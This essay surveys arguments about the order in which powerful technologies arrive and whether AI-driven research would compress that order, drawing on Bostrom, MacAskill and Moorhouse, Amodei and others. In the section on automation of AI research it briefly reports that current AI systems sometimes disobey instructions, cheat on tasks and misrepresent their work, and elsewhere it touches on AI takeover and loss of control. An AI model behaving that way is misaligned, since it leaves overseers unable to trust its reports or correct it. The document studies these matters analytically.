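# Technologies that arrive together after transformative AI, and what can still be chosen about their order

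## Why the order of technologies was thought to matter

In the literature on technology policy and large-scale risk, sequencing means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive or come into use. Interest in it comes from the observation that two histories can end with the same inventions but differ greatly in how much harm people suffer on the way.

Biology gives the plainest example. Suppose two technologies are coming. One is a vaccine platform, a general method in which only the disease-specific part has to change, so that making a new vaccine takes weeks instead of years. The other is a set of cheap tools that a small group could use to design and make a more dangerous virus. If the platform comes first, people can quickly make a vaccine when the first engineered outbreak occurs. If the design tools come first, there is an interval, perhaps a long one, in which anyone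 with the tools can do harm and nobody has the remedy. The same two technologies arrive in both cases, but the outcomes differ because of that interval and what people manage to do before it begins.

### Differential technological development

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a possible early case of this idea in the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

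The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern name, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Even if a technology with large commercial potential is banned, someone will probably build it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could cause an existential catastrophe. People can still affect the rate of development, and potentially the sequence. Bostrom therefore proposes slowing the "implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In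 biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons and the means of spreading them.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, restates the principle with "development" in place of "implementation". The two can happen at very different times. For example, a country may invent a vaccine long before it can give it to everyone.

Scientists often respond to proposals to cut a field's funding by saying that cuts are futile because someone will build whatever is feasible anyway. Bostrom remarks that almost nobody raises this objection when a government offers more money, though it applies equally to increases. He then grants the premise for the sake of argument. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can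 give. He compares this to pouring sand into a box. How one pours determines where the sand piles up first, but the box fills if the pouring continues. Even if the conjecture is true, funding can still affect when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks that the 2002 paper gave up on bans too quickly. Door locks are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too costly to pursue. His more serious objection is that it is hard to sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. A country with a missile shield may feel freer to strike first, even though the shield looks defensive. Some well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously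 defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. He grants that the answer is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. But the principle was meant for technologies that do not exist yet, and his objection is stronger for those.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, offer a finer classification that helps somewhat, based on how technologies affect one another. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Three other kinds reduce risk: safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, defensive technologies leave it as it is and blunt its effects, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less danger. In the pathogen example, design software that refuses to work on dangerous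 viruses would be a safety technology, the vaccine platform a defensive one, and a research method that yields the same medical knowledge without handling live viruses a substitute. The paper's model case is climate policy, which already applies the principle by giving preference to the advancement of low-emission technologies. Applying the principle requires that somebody can foresee or recognise a technology's effects and that somebody can shift its timing. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. The missile shield remains ambiguous under any of these labels, but using the classification requires people to name the danger that a technology is supposed to address.

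### The technologies to be placed in order

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, chiefly by doing most research work. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of that size would mean a doubling about every two weeks, though Bostrom puts little weight on the extrapolation. His own argument concerns the stronger notion of superintelligence, meaning machines that surpass human beings in general intelligence. Superintelligence got its own place in the order because it would bring a grave danger itself and also affect nearly every other danger.

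Atomically precise manufacturing, or "nanotechnology" in the strong sense, is the proposed ability to build objects by placing molecules exactly. Bostrom describes a general assembler that takes a design, feedstock chemicals and energy, and builds a wide range of structures with every atom in place. He feared that such a device could make bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere. He also feared that these robots would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, and that regulators would struggle to find the builders because they would need neither rare isotopes nor large plants. In 2002 he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a list of sudden extinction risks ordered roughly by probability.

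Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as the original would. It needs high-throughput scanning, image processing, models of neurons and a great deal of computing power, but it may not need a major new theory of how thinking works. People treated it separately because it offered a second way to reach machine intelligence, and the resulting minds might have human motives.

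### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology because a well-made superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Such a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people do and know better when to take precautions. If it led to a single decision-making authority for the whole world, it could also end arms races. Building superintelligence first would therefore leave the world with one great danger to get through instead of two in a row.

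In an invented example, nanotechnology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, superintelligence carries a 20% chance, and a successful superintelligence removes the nanotechnology risk entirely. The total risk is then 20% if superintelligence comes first and 28% if nanotechnology does (10% plus 20% of the remaining 90%). Raising the figure for superintelligence does not reverse the result, which is why Bostrom could say there might be a case for hastening it even if it were the riskiest technology of all. On these assumptions, the argument fails only if going through nanotechnology first makes the world much better at handling superintelligence, cutting that risk from 20% to below about 11%.

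In an endnote, Bostrom sketches a case for developing nanotechnology before superintelligence. Nanotechnology might be the easier challenge, and coping with it might force countries to build better institutions and learn to cooperate before superintelligence arrives. But nanotechnology could also yield better computer hardware, which would make machine intelligence easier to build and bring it sooner. Bostrom claims only a prima facie case for developing superintelligence first.

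Bostrom gave another reason for the same order in the 2002 paper. Superintelligence, he wrote, would make nanotechnology advance much faster and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence. Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, since an AI that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. He also suspects that fashion influences what people count as protective, because around 2002 many worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, and now the reverse is true.

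### Risks of waiting and risks of crossing

The asymmetry determines which technology should come first, but not how soon. To address speed, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there, as with asteroid impacts or war between armed countries with no authority above them. A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is over. Its size has no simple relation to how long the transition takes, just as running through a minefield at double speed does not halve the danger. Superintelligence and nanotechnology both pose step risks, and the argument about order is that superintelligence, if it goes well, would remove much of the danger from nanotechnology.

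State risks are a reason to hurry, but step risks are a reason to take time to prepare. Bostrom judged the present state risk to be low. He thought an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stood still, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might allow much more preparation. He also expected superintelligence itself to become less risky over several decades, as researchers worked on the control problem (how to keep such a system doing what its makers intend) and as international cooperation and general good sense perhaps improved. Together, his two arguments imply that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, but no earlier than that order requires.

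*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) extends the reasoning to cases where nobody manages to slow the other technologies. Since AI probably carries the largest step risk, another year of delay might still lower the total risk. But a delay of centuries would not, because humanity would have to develop the other technologies without a superintelligence's help, and together those steps carry far more risk than waiting does.

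Much depends on the claim that waiting does little harm. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars, and nobody has seen a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations at about our present stage. It is probably not a runaway AI, which would itself spread visibly. Dangers that come before AI would then deserve more weight, and the case for hurrying would be stronger. But the hard step could equally lie in the past, for instance at the origin of life, so the objection weakens confidence in Bostrom's estimate without supplying a better one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives another reason for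 speed. In its model, small groups trail large organisations by a fixed number of years, so faster science widens the gap in capability between them and favours defence.

### Emulation before AI?

Emulation was a harder case because the safer-looking technology would come first, but the more powerful one, AI, would still follow. Bostrom saw real advantages in this order. For example, if a careful team led its rivals by six months and ran its emulated researchers at 100,000 times human speed, they would have fifty thousand years of thinking time to work out how to build AI safely. But the world would then go through two transitions, first to emulation and then to AI. If the first fails with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, the total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂, and the emulations would have to make AI much safer to offset the added danger.

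Research towards brain emulation might well produce "neuromorphic" AI first, meaning machines that borrow parts of the brain's design without reproducing anyone's mind. Bostrom calls this a technology coupling, where work on one technology has a robust tendency to lead to another. He expected neuromorphic AI to be less safe on average than AI that engineers design from the ground up, and concluded that emulation first should appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's chances of managing AI. He also cautioned that a push for emulation changes the order only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly before emulation.

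### The decades in between

These arguments implicitly assume that there will be plenty of time. Bostrom expected the risk from superintelligence to decline over a "multidecadal timeframe", listed the coming century's mistakes among the things humanity might learn from, and was confident in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. He never states as a premise that the major technologies will arrive decades apart. But most of the benefit of a good order depends on gaps of roughly that length, because people need time to build factories, pass laws and train workers before the next danger arrives.

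Bostrom points out that a "universal accelerator" that sped up literally everything would merely rescale time and change no outcome. The difficulty arises when only some things speed up. AI that does research could speed up invention while legislatures, construction and learning from experience stayed closer to their old pace. Bostrom's 2002 remark about the steeper curve for nanotechnology had already suggested such an effect, since it treated the arrival of one technology on the list as a cause of the next.

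In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the prospect that AI will bring many such technologies within a few years. Some people conclude that the only choice left would then be how to govern AI itself. The order of technologies due at nearly the same time is easier to swap, as Bostrom noticed with emulation, but swapping it gives a shorter head start. If a vaccine platform and cheap pathogen design were due eighteen months apart instead of twenty years, it is unclear whether making sure the platform came first would still be worth the effort.

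## The argument that AI research would compress a century into a decade

Compression means that technologies which would otherwise have come over many decades arrive within a few years of one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest case for expecting this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless countries agree to slow AI down. They call such a large and sustained rise in the pace of progress a technology explosion. An intelligence explosion is narrower and happens when AI systems do AI research and AI itself then improves much faster. It would help bring on a technology explosion, but their argument does not require it.

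In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, starting in 1925. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They worry that people would have to make decisions of that weight, which they call grand challenges, in quick succession and with little time for each.

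### How research effort would grow

The argument starts from a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. Their estimate combines two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies each year, before counting any improvement in the copies' abilities. One of the paper's notes gives a less favourable rule, under which a tenfold gain in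 training efficiency would cut running costs only about threefold. AI research effort would then grow about eightfold a year, still far faster than human research effort.

While AI contributes little to research, its growth barely increases the total research effort. This changes when AI and people contribute equally. If each contributes one unit, a year later people contribute 1.04 and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown from 2 to about 26. The following year, the total grows about 24-fold, because almost all of the effort now comes from AI. This assumes that the share of AI systems doing research stays roughly constant.

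MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one scenario in which growth of 25-fold a year slows and another in which it continues. In the first, conservative scenario, limits on electric power stop training runs from getting bigger at about the time of parity, and there is no intelligence explosion. Algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year throughout, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

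They thought that parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. A more recent estimate suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that AI systems use about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with roughly ten million human researchers worldwide. The missing piece is therefore AI that can do expert-level research at about the present running cost.

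### From effort to progress

More research effort does not produce progress in proportion. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse use what economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant.

The exponent λ represents "stepping on toes": researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as much effort speeds up progress only about 32 times. The exponent β represents "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. They set β at 2.4. When technology has doubled by this measure, the same researchers improve it only about a fifth as fast, and restoring the old pace takes about nine times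 as many. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern between 1930 and 2020, when the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same.

Both values come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed λ rather than measuring it and then fit β to the data. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, growth in A settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. In this argument, "a century of progress" means a hundred years of growth at that rate, which raises A about 3.5-fold.

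Fitting that century into ten years would require a 600-fold rise in research effort, S, over the decade, according to the paper. S first has to jump 21.5-fold to reach ten times the ordinary pace at once, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is about 10. After that, ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly, so S has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep the pace up. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies S by about 29, and 21.5 × 29 is a little over 600.

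The calculation is somewhat generous because it puts the 21.5-fold jump on the first day. If effort instead rises 600-fold at a steady rate, the equation gives about 71 years of progress, and a full century requires a rise of about 2,700-fold. For the conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a ten-million-fold rise would multiply A by about 50, which is over three hundred years' worth of progress. Steady growth gives a factor of about 33, or 280 years. Neither correction weakens the argument much, because a 2,700-fold rise over ten years requires growth of about 2.2-fold a year, and even the conservative scenario has fivefold growth. The choice of λ doesn't matter much either. If adding researchers in parallel doesn't make each one less productive (λ = 1, with β at the matching value of 3.1), the ten-million-fold rise gives about 310 years.

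The equation also implies that progress would speed up greatly within the decade. An acceleration factor is the number of years of progress, at today's pace, that a field makes in one calendar year. With effort growing fivefold a year, the factor for technology as a whole is about 2 in the first year after parity and about 40 in the tenth. Two technologies that would ordinarily arrive twenty years apart would arrive about three years apart if the first came right at parity, but only about six months apart if both came at the end of the decade.

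### Experiments and laboratories

So far the equation treats research as pure thinking. But researchers also need equipment and hands in the laboratory, and they often have to wait for one result before they can plan the next experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow things down, and they adjust for it by splitting research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P:

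S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of spending on research and development. If P does not grow, C must jump 80-fold to reach ten times the ordinary pace, then grow by about 57% a year to maintain it. The jump and the growth together raise the requirement about twelvefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to tenfold, so compressing a century into a decade takes a 10,000-fold rise in cognitive effort instead of a 1,000-fold rise. They compare this with a ten-billion-fold rise at the low end, although their own table gives a ten-million-fold rise, which is still a thousand times the requirement.

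The table below applies both versions of the equation to effort that grows at a steady rate over ten years.

| Rise in cognitive effort over ten years | Years of progress if only thinking counts | Years of progress if laboratories do not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 600-fold | 71 | 42 |
| 1,000-fold | 81 | 46 |
| 10,000-fold | 126 | 72 |
| 10,000,000-fold | 280 | 171 |

With steady growth and fixed laboratories, then, the 10,000-fold rise falls short of a century, but the conservative scenario still passes it comfortably.

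A more basic problem is the form of the equation. Since C^0.7 rises without limit, it implies that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. Many people doubt this, including the economist Charles Jones. In his model, the tasks that are hardest to speed up hold back the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede part of the point in a note that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. If AI researchers first do the work that can proceed in parallel, until almost everything left has to happen in sequence, the pace of progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold rise in effort would then bring the pace to about thirteen times today's by the end of the decade, even without fishing out. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case then "no longer seems clear". If effort grows steadily, the pace averages only about seven times today's, which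 gives 70 years of progress in the decade, and fishing out would reduce that further.

They still think that physical limits will not prevent compression, for three reasons. One is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest. Medicine and high-energy physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly, and even experimental fields could reuse old data or replace some experiments with simulations. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to show that computation can sometimes replace experiments. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one, though they add that it mostly gives a protein's final shape and that experiments can reveal more.

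Their second reason is that people would use scarce equipment far better. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to choosing the right ones and analysing the results. People would also have strong incentives to run more experiments, at first by moving human workers into laboratories under AI direction and later by using robots. The third reason is that AI researchers could be better than human ones. Developers could train AI systems solely for science, which human brains did not evolve to do. Such systems could master many fields at once and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

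These reasons support a high average rate of progress more than the early arrival of any particular technology. A decade with extraordinary mathematics and hardly any new medicine could count as a century in a decade, but a vaccine platform would arrive late. Choosing experiments better reduces how many researchers have to run, which can save a great deal of time, but it does not make a cell culture grow faster. The third reason adds to the supply of good thinking, which the equation already assumes to be enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that a few years might pass between the rise in research effort and the resulting technology, but they think this would delay the start of the fast decade rather than prevent it.

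### Amodei's compressed century in biology

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), arrives at a similar number without a growth model. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI systems, but he also worked as a biologist, and his argument is about how biological discoveries are made. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would be able to direct experiments, order materials and control laboratory equipment. He asks how much this extra intelligence would add in a given field before a shortage of something else limited progress.

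He lists five things that could become scarce or set a limit:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own rate and many experiments have to follow one another
- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas and too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as the law on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits
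- the laws of physics

Biology faces most of these limits, but Amodei still expects a large acceleration there because he thinks that a very small number of discoveries, about one a year, drives more than half of the field's progress. Most are ways of measuring or altering living things, such as gene sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that their rate depends mainly on talent, because the same few scientists tend to make them, often in small projects that nobody thought promising. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general. As most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once. He therefore guesses that AI could raise the rate at least tenfold and deliver the next 50 to 100 years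 of biology in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

The CRISPR story is decent evidence that good ideas can lie unused for decades. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI could find them, because it is easy to see in hindsight which bacterial oddity deserved attention. Without hindsight, there are thousands of candidates, and testing them requires slow experiments.

Amodei is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in a single year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Clinical trials worry him less. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge trial to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. He thinks that if AI produced drugs with large effects, each could realistically take about a year, with many in trials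 at the same time.

Older debates about the order of technologies included whole brain emulation, or uploading a human mind. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles probably put it more than ten years after powerful AI, even with AI's help. If he is right, the compressed decade would bring advanced biology but not whole brain emulation.

### Whether AI research would speed itself up

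In the equation above, research effort rises because people build more computers and better AI. An intelligence explosion would add a feedback loop, since better AI software would supply more research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this loop a roughly even chance of sustaining itself. The newer evidence concerns the same two exponents.

Let A now stand for the quality of AI software. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI systems do all AI research, research effort is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). They call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, each improvement raises research effort by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress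 gradually slows. For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values give an r of only about 0.3, so ordinary technological progress would not accelerate itself in this way.

For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from the history of three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. A doubling now takes about 4.5 months, so after nine doublings, or roughly a year and a half, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

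The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The average λ of 1.40 also looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. Chan and colleagues suggest that, because computing power was growing rapidly in the same years, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make r too high. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.75, reaching the tenfold pace takes about two and a half years instead of one and a half.

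Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that they name. Another is the supply of computing power and data. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if the experiments needed to improve the largest models have to grow in step with those models, but nobody knows whether they have to. Data is less of a problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can make attempts and check the results, than in biology, where checking may mean a slow experiment. The third friction is that some tasks may be hard to automate. There is no good evidence on which tasks these would be, but one theoretical analysis suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this friction. The last is time, as a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are.

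Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the assumption that more copies of an AI can substitute for a better one, since no number of first-year computer science students could match one outstanding researcher. He separates efficiency, which is how much research a given computer can do on tasks that AI already performs, from capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can perform. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks. His central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, and the explosion fails if either is below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, but the true chance could be lower because he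 leaves out the possibility that training runs or experiments run short of computing power.

Tadepalli's estimate is no firmer than the even odds that MacAskill and Moorhouse gave in 2025, though he does identify the most helpful thing to measure, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Compression also does not depend entirely on his figure. Even with no feedback loop and no improvement in algorithms after parity, the thousandfold growth in computing power in the conservative scenario would give about 80 years of progress in a decade if progress depended only on thinking, or 46 if laboratories stayed fixed. Conversely, Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. An intelligence explosion would bring parity sooner and greatly increase the supply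 of thinking, but it would not remove the doubts about laboratories.

### How much AI research is already automated

Chan and colleagues collect some measures that AI companies publish about their own use of AI. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single-digit percentages in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically every part of the company, and Google reports it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

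None of these figures measures how much faster AI research has become. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI takes over 80% of that work without using any of their time, they still have 60% of their old workload and can do the same research only about 1.7 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because people have to check what the AI wrote. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

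Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by the middle of 2028. They call this extrapolation tentative, and they want governments to require companies to report the figures that would show whether AI research is accelerating.

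## The view that only the governance of AI is left to choose

If research speeds up as much as these estimates suggest, technologies that would ordinarily arrive twenty years apart might arrive six months apart. Governments can pass emergency laws faster than that, but major legislation often takes longer, and arranging for one invention to come before another would be harder still. Some people therefore think that anyone who worries about engineered viruses or nanotechnology should work on AI and leave the rest until later. Their reasoning has three premises:

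1. Transformative AI comes before the other powerful technologies.
2. The others then follow so closely that nobody can plan their order separately.
3. Whoever controls the AI systems controls what they invent.

People who hold this view conclude that choosing the order of technologies comes down to aligning and governing AI. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals that people intend, and governing it includes deciding who may use it and for what. If both go well, the people in charge can have AI develop a vaccine platform and refuse to design viruses. If either goes badly, earlier work on vaccines will probably not make up for the failure.

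### Swamping

People could still try to settle the order in advance by working now on the technologies they want first. The usual reply is that AI will swamp this early work, because it will soon do in months what took people years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the overall view but accept this reply for drug discovery. If AI soon becomes much better at finding drugs, paying people to search for drug candidates by hand today has limited benefit, because their work makes a real difference only until the AI arrives, "after which your early efforts will be swamped".

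Suppose a vaccine platform needs 30 more years of research at today's pace, and transformative AI arrives in ten years and makes the field ten times as fast. The 20 years' worth of work remaining when AI arrives then takes two years, so the platform is ready after 12 years. If a donor pays for an extra five years' worth of work before AI arrives, only 15 years' worth remains, and the platform is ready after 11.5 years. The donation brings the platform forward by six months, compared with five years if there were no AI.

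A head start of h years shrinks to h/a years, where a is the factor by which the field speeds up. If a rises to 40, five years of work saves only about six and a half weeks. Even if a is only ten, the donor can expect to save at most six months, because AI researchers might take a different route that doesn't use the early results.

Early work can save years if it finishes before AI arrives. A platform that needs only 12 more years of research would be ready after 10.2 years without the donation, but could be ready after seven with it. Early work also keeps its full value where AI cannot speed things up. A study that follows vaccinated people for five years takes five years even if AI designs it, so starting it now could save all of that time.

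Drug screening is also an example that favours the swamping argument. The benefit of an ordinary drug grows roughly with the time patients have it, so arriving six months early is worth about a tenth as much as arriving five years early. For a protective technology, a small gain in time can matter more. If pathogen design tools are due three months before the vaccine platform, bringing the platform forward by six months puts it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that getting a helpful AI tool even a few months sooner during an intelligence explosion could ensure that it arrives before the problem it is meant to solve.

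So swamping makes head starts much shorter, but people could still change which technology comes first. To do that, they would need to know both arrival dates to within a few months, perhaps ten years ahead, and nobody can forecast technology that well. They would also gain only three months to make and distribute vaccines. These practical difficulties are the best support for the premise that nobody can plan the order separately.

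### Who has held the view

The argument owes much to Bostrom, but he did not make it. The first premise turns his 2014 recommendation, that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, into a forecast. He had come closer to the second premise in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field. But he still cared about what came before superintelligence, and suggested in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that the most attractive path might be to improve human biological cognition first, for instance through genetic engineering.

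The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) came closer to the full argument in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He described an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold and has working nanotechnology about a week later, though he acknowledged that he had made up the scenario. If something like it happened, later events would run at the AI's speed, and people would have no time to arrange their order. He also described a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself. This goes beyond the third premise, because the AI's own goals would then matter more than its owner's instructions.

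Yudkowsky judged separately for each technology whether AI would come first. He thought AI would almost certainly precede brain emulation, because scanning a brain neuron by neuron would probably require advanced nanotechnology, and by then people would have far more computing power than they needed to build AI. But he treated the order of AI and nanotechnology as open, and preferred AI first for much the same reason as Bostrom. He also counted faster computers as harmful, because they make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. So he still thought about the order of technologies up to the arrival of AI.

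Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for concentrating on AI safety. A small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing down a dangerous one takes the cooperation of most people, and stopping it usually takes everyone's. Someone with a small budget can therefore do more by helping to make AI safe than by trying to slow nanotechnology.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, which argues for more reflection about where technology is heading, states the view more briefly. It says that AI will probably control the future of every part of space that Earth's civilisation can reach, "absent a catastrophe before then", and that all other applications of better thinking therefore matter, in the end, through their influence on AI. The quoted phrase states the first premise as a condition. The conclusion does not hold if, for example,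 an engineered pandemic destroys civilisation before anyone builds such an AI.

### All or nothing, or most of the effort

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse described an "all or nothing" view as common among people who expect superintelligent AI, citing Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes. On this view, alignment is the only thing worth preparing for now, because people will either fail to align AI and permanently lose control of the future, or succeed and then use AI to solve all their other problems.

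This claim is stronger than the conclusion of the three-premise argument, which also covers governance. The difference matters because an AI perfectly aligned with a dictator's wishes would solve the dictator's problems and might leave other people worse off. MacAskill and Moorhouse also object that some problems will arise, and some chances to deal with them will pass, before superintelligence can help.

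The claim that AI deserves most of the effort is weaker and more defensible, and it requires none of the three premises. Someone could expect an engineered pandemic before transformative AI, and nanotechnology decades after it, and still think that AI is the greatest danger or that too few people work on it. The claim also leaves room for other work, since the tenth person to work on vaccine platforms might do more good than the ten-thousandth person to work on AI.

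MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept much of this. They think that AI takeover gets far less attention than it should, but that a "single-issue voter on AI" is probably making a mistake. They also note that people who take the intelligence explosion seriously have mostly discussed a few risks, including loss of control over AI and catastrophe from biological weapons. Anyone who fully believed the all-or-nothing view would have little reason to work on preventing biological attacks. This suggests that many people who seem to hold that view hold the weaker claim, or expect dangerous biology to arrive before AI can deal with it.

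### Whether the conclusion follows

The conclusion fails if any one of the premises is false. Suppose cheap tools for designing viruses arrive before transformative AI. People would have to face the first engineered outbreak with the vaccines they already have, and good control of AI would come too late to help. Or suppose the tools and the vaccine platform both arrive after AI, but eight years apart. Governments could fund the platform and restrict the tools much as they would today, so influencing the order would remain a separate task, though AI would make it easier. Or suppose everything arrives after AI and at nearly the same time, but dozens of groups have capable AI systems. If a careful leading company refused to design viruses, another group could still do it.

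The premise about control also conflates a situation in which somebody has the power to set the order of technologies with one in which there is no order left to set.

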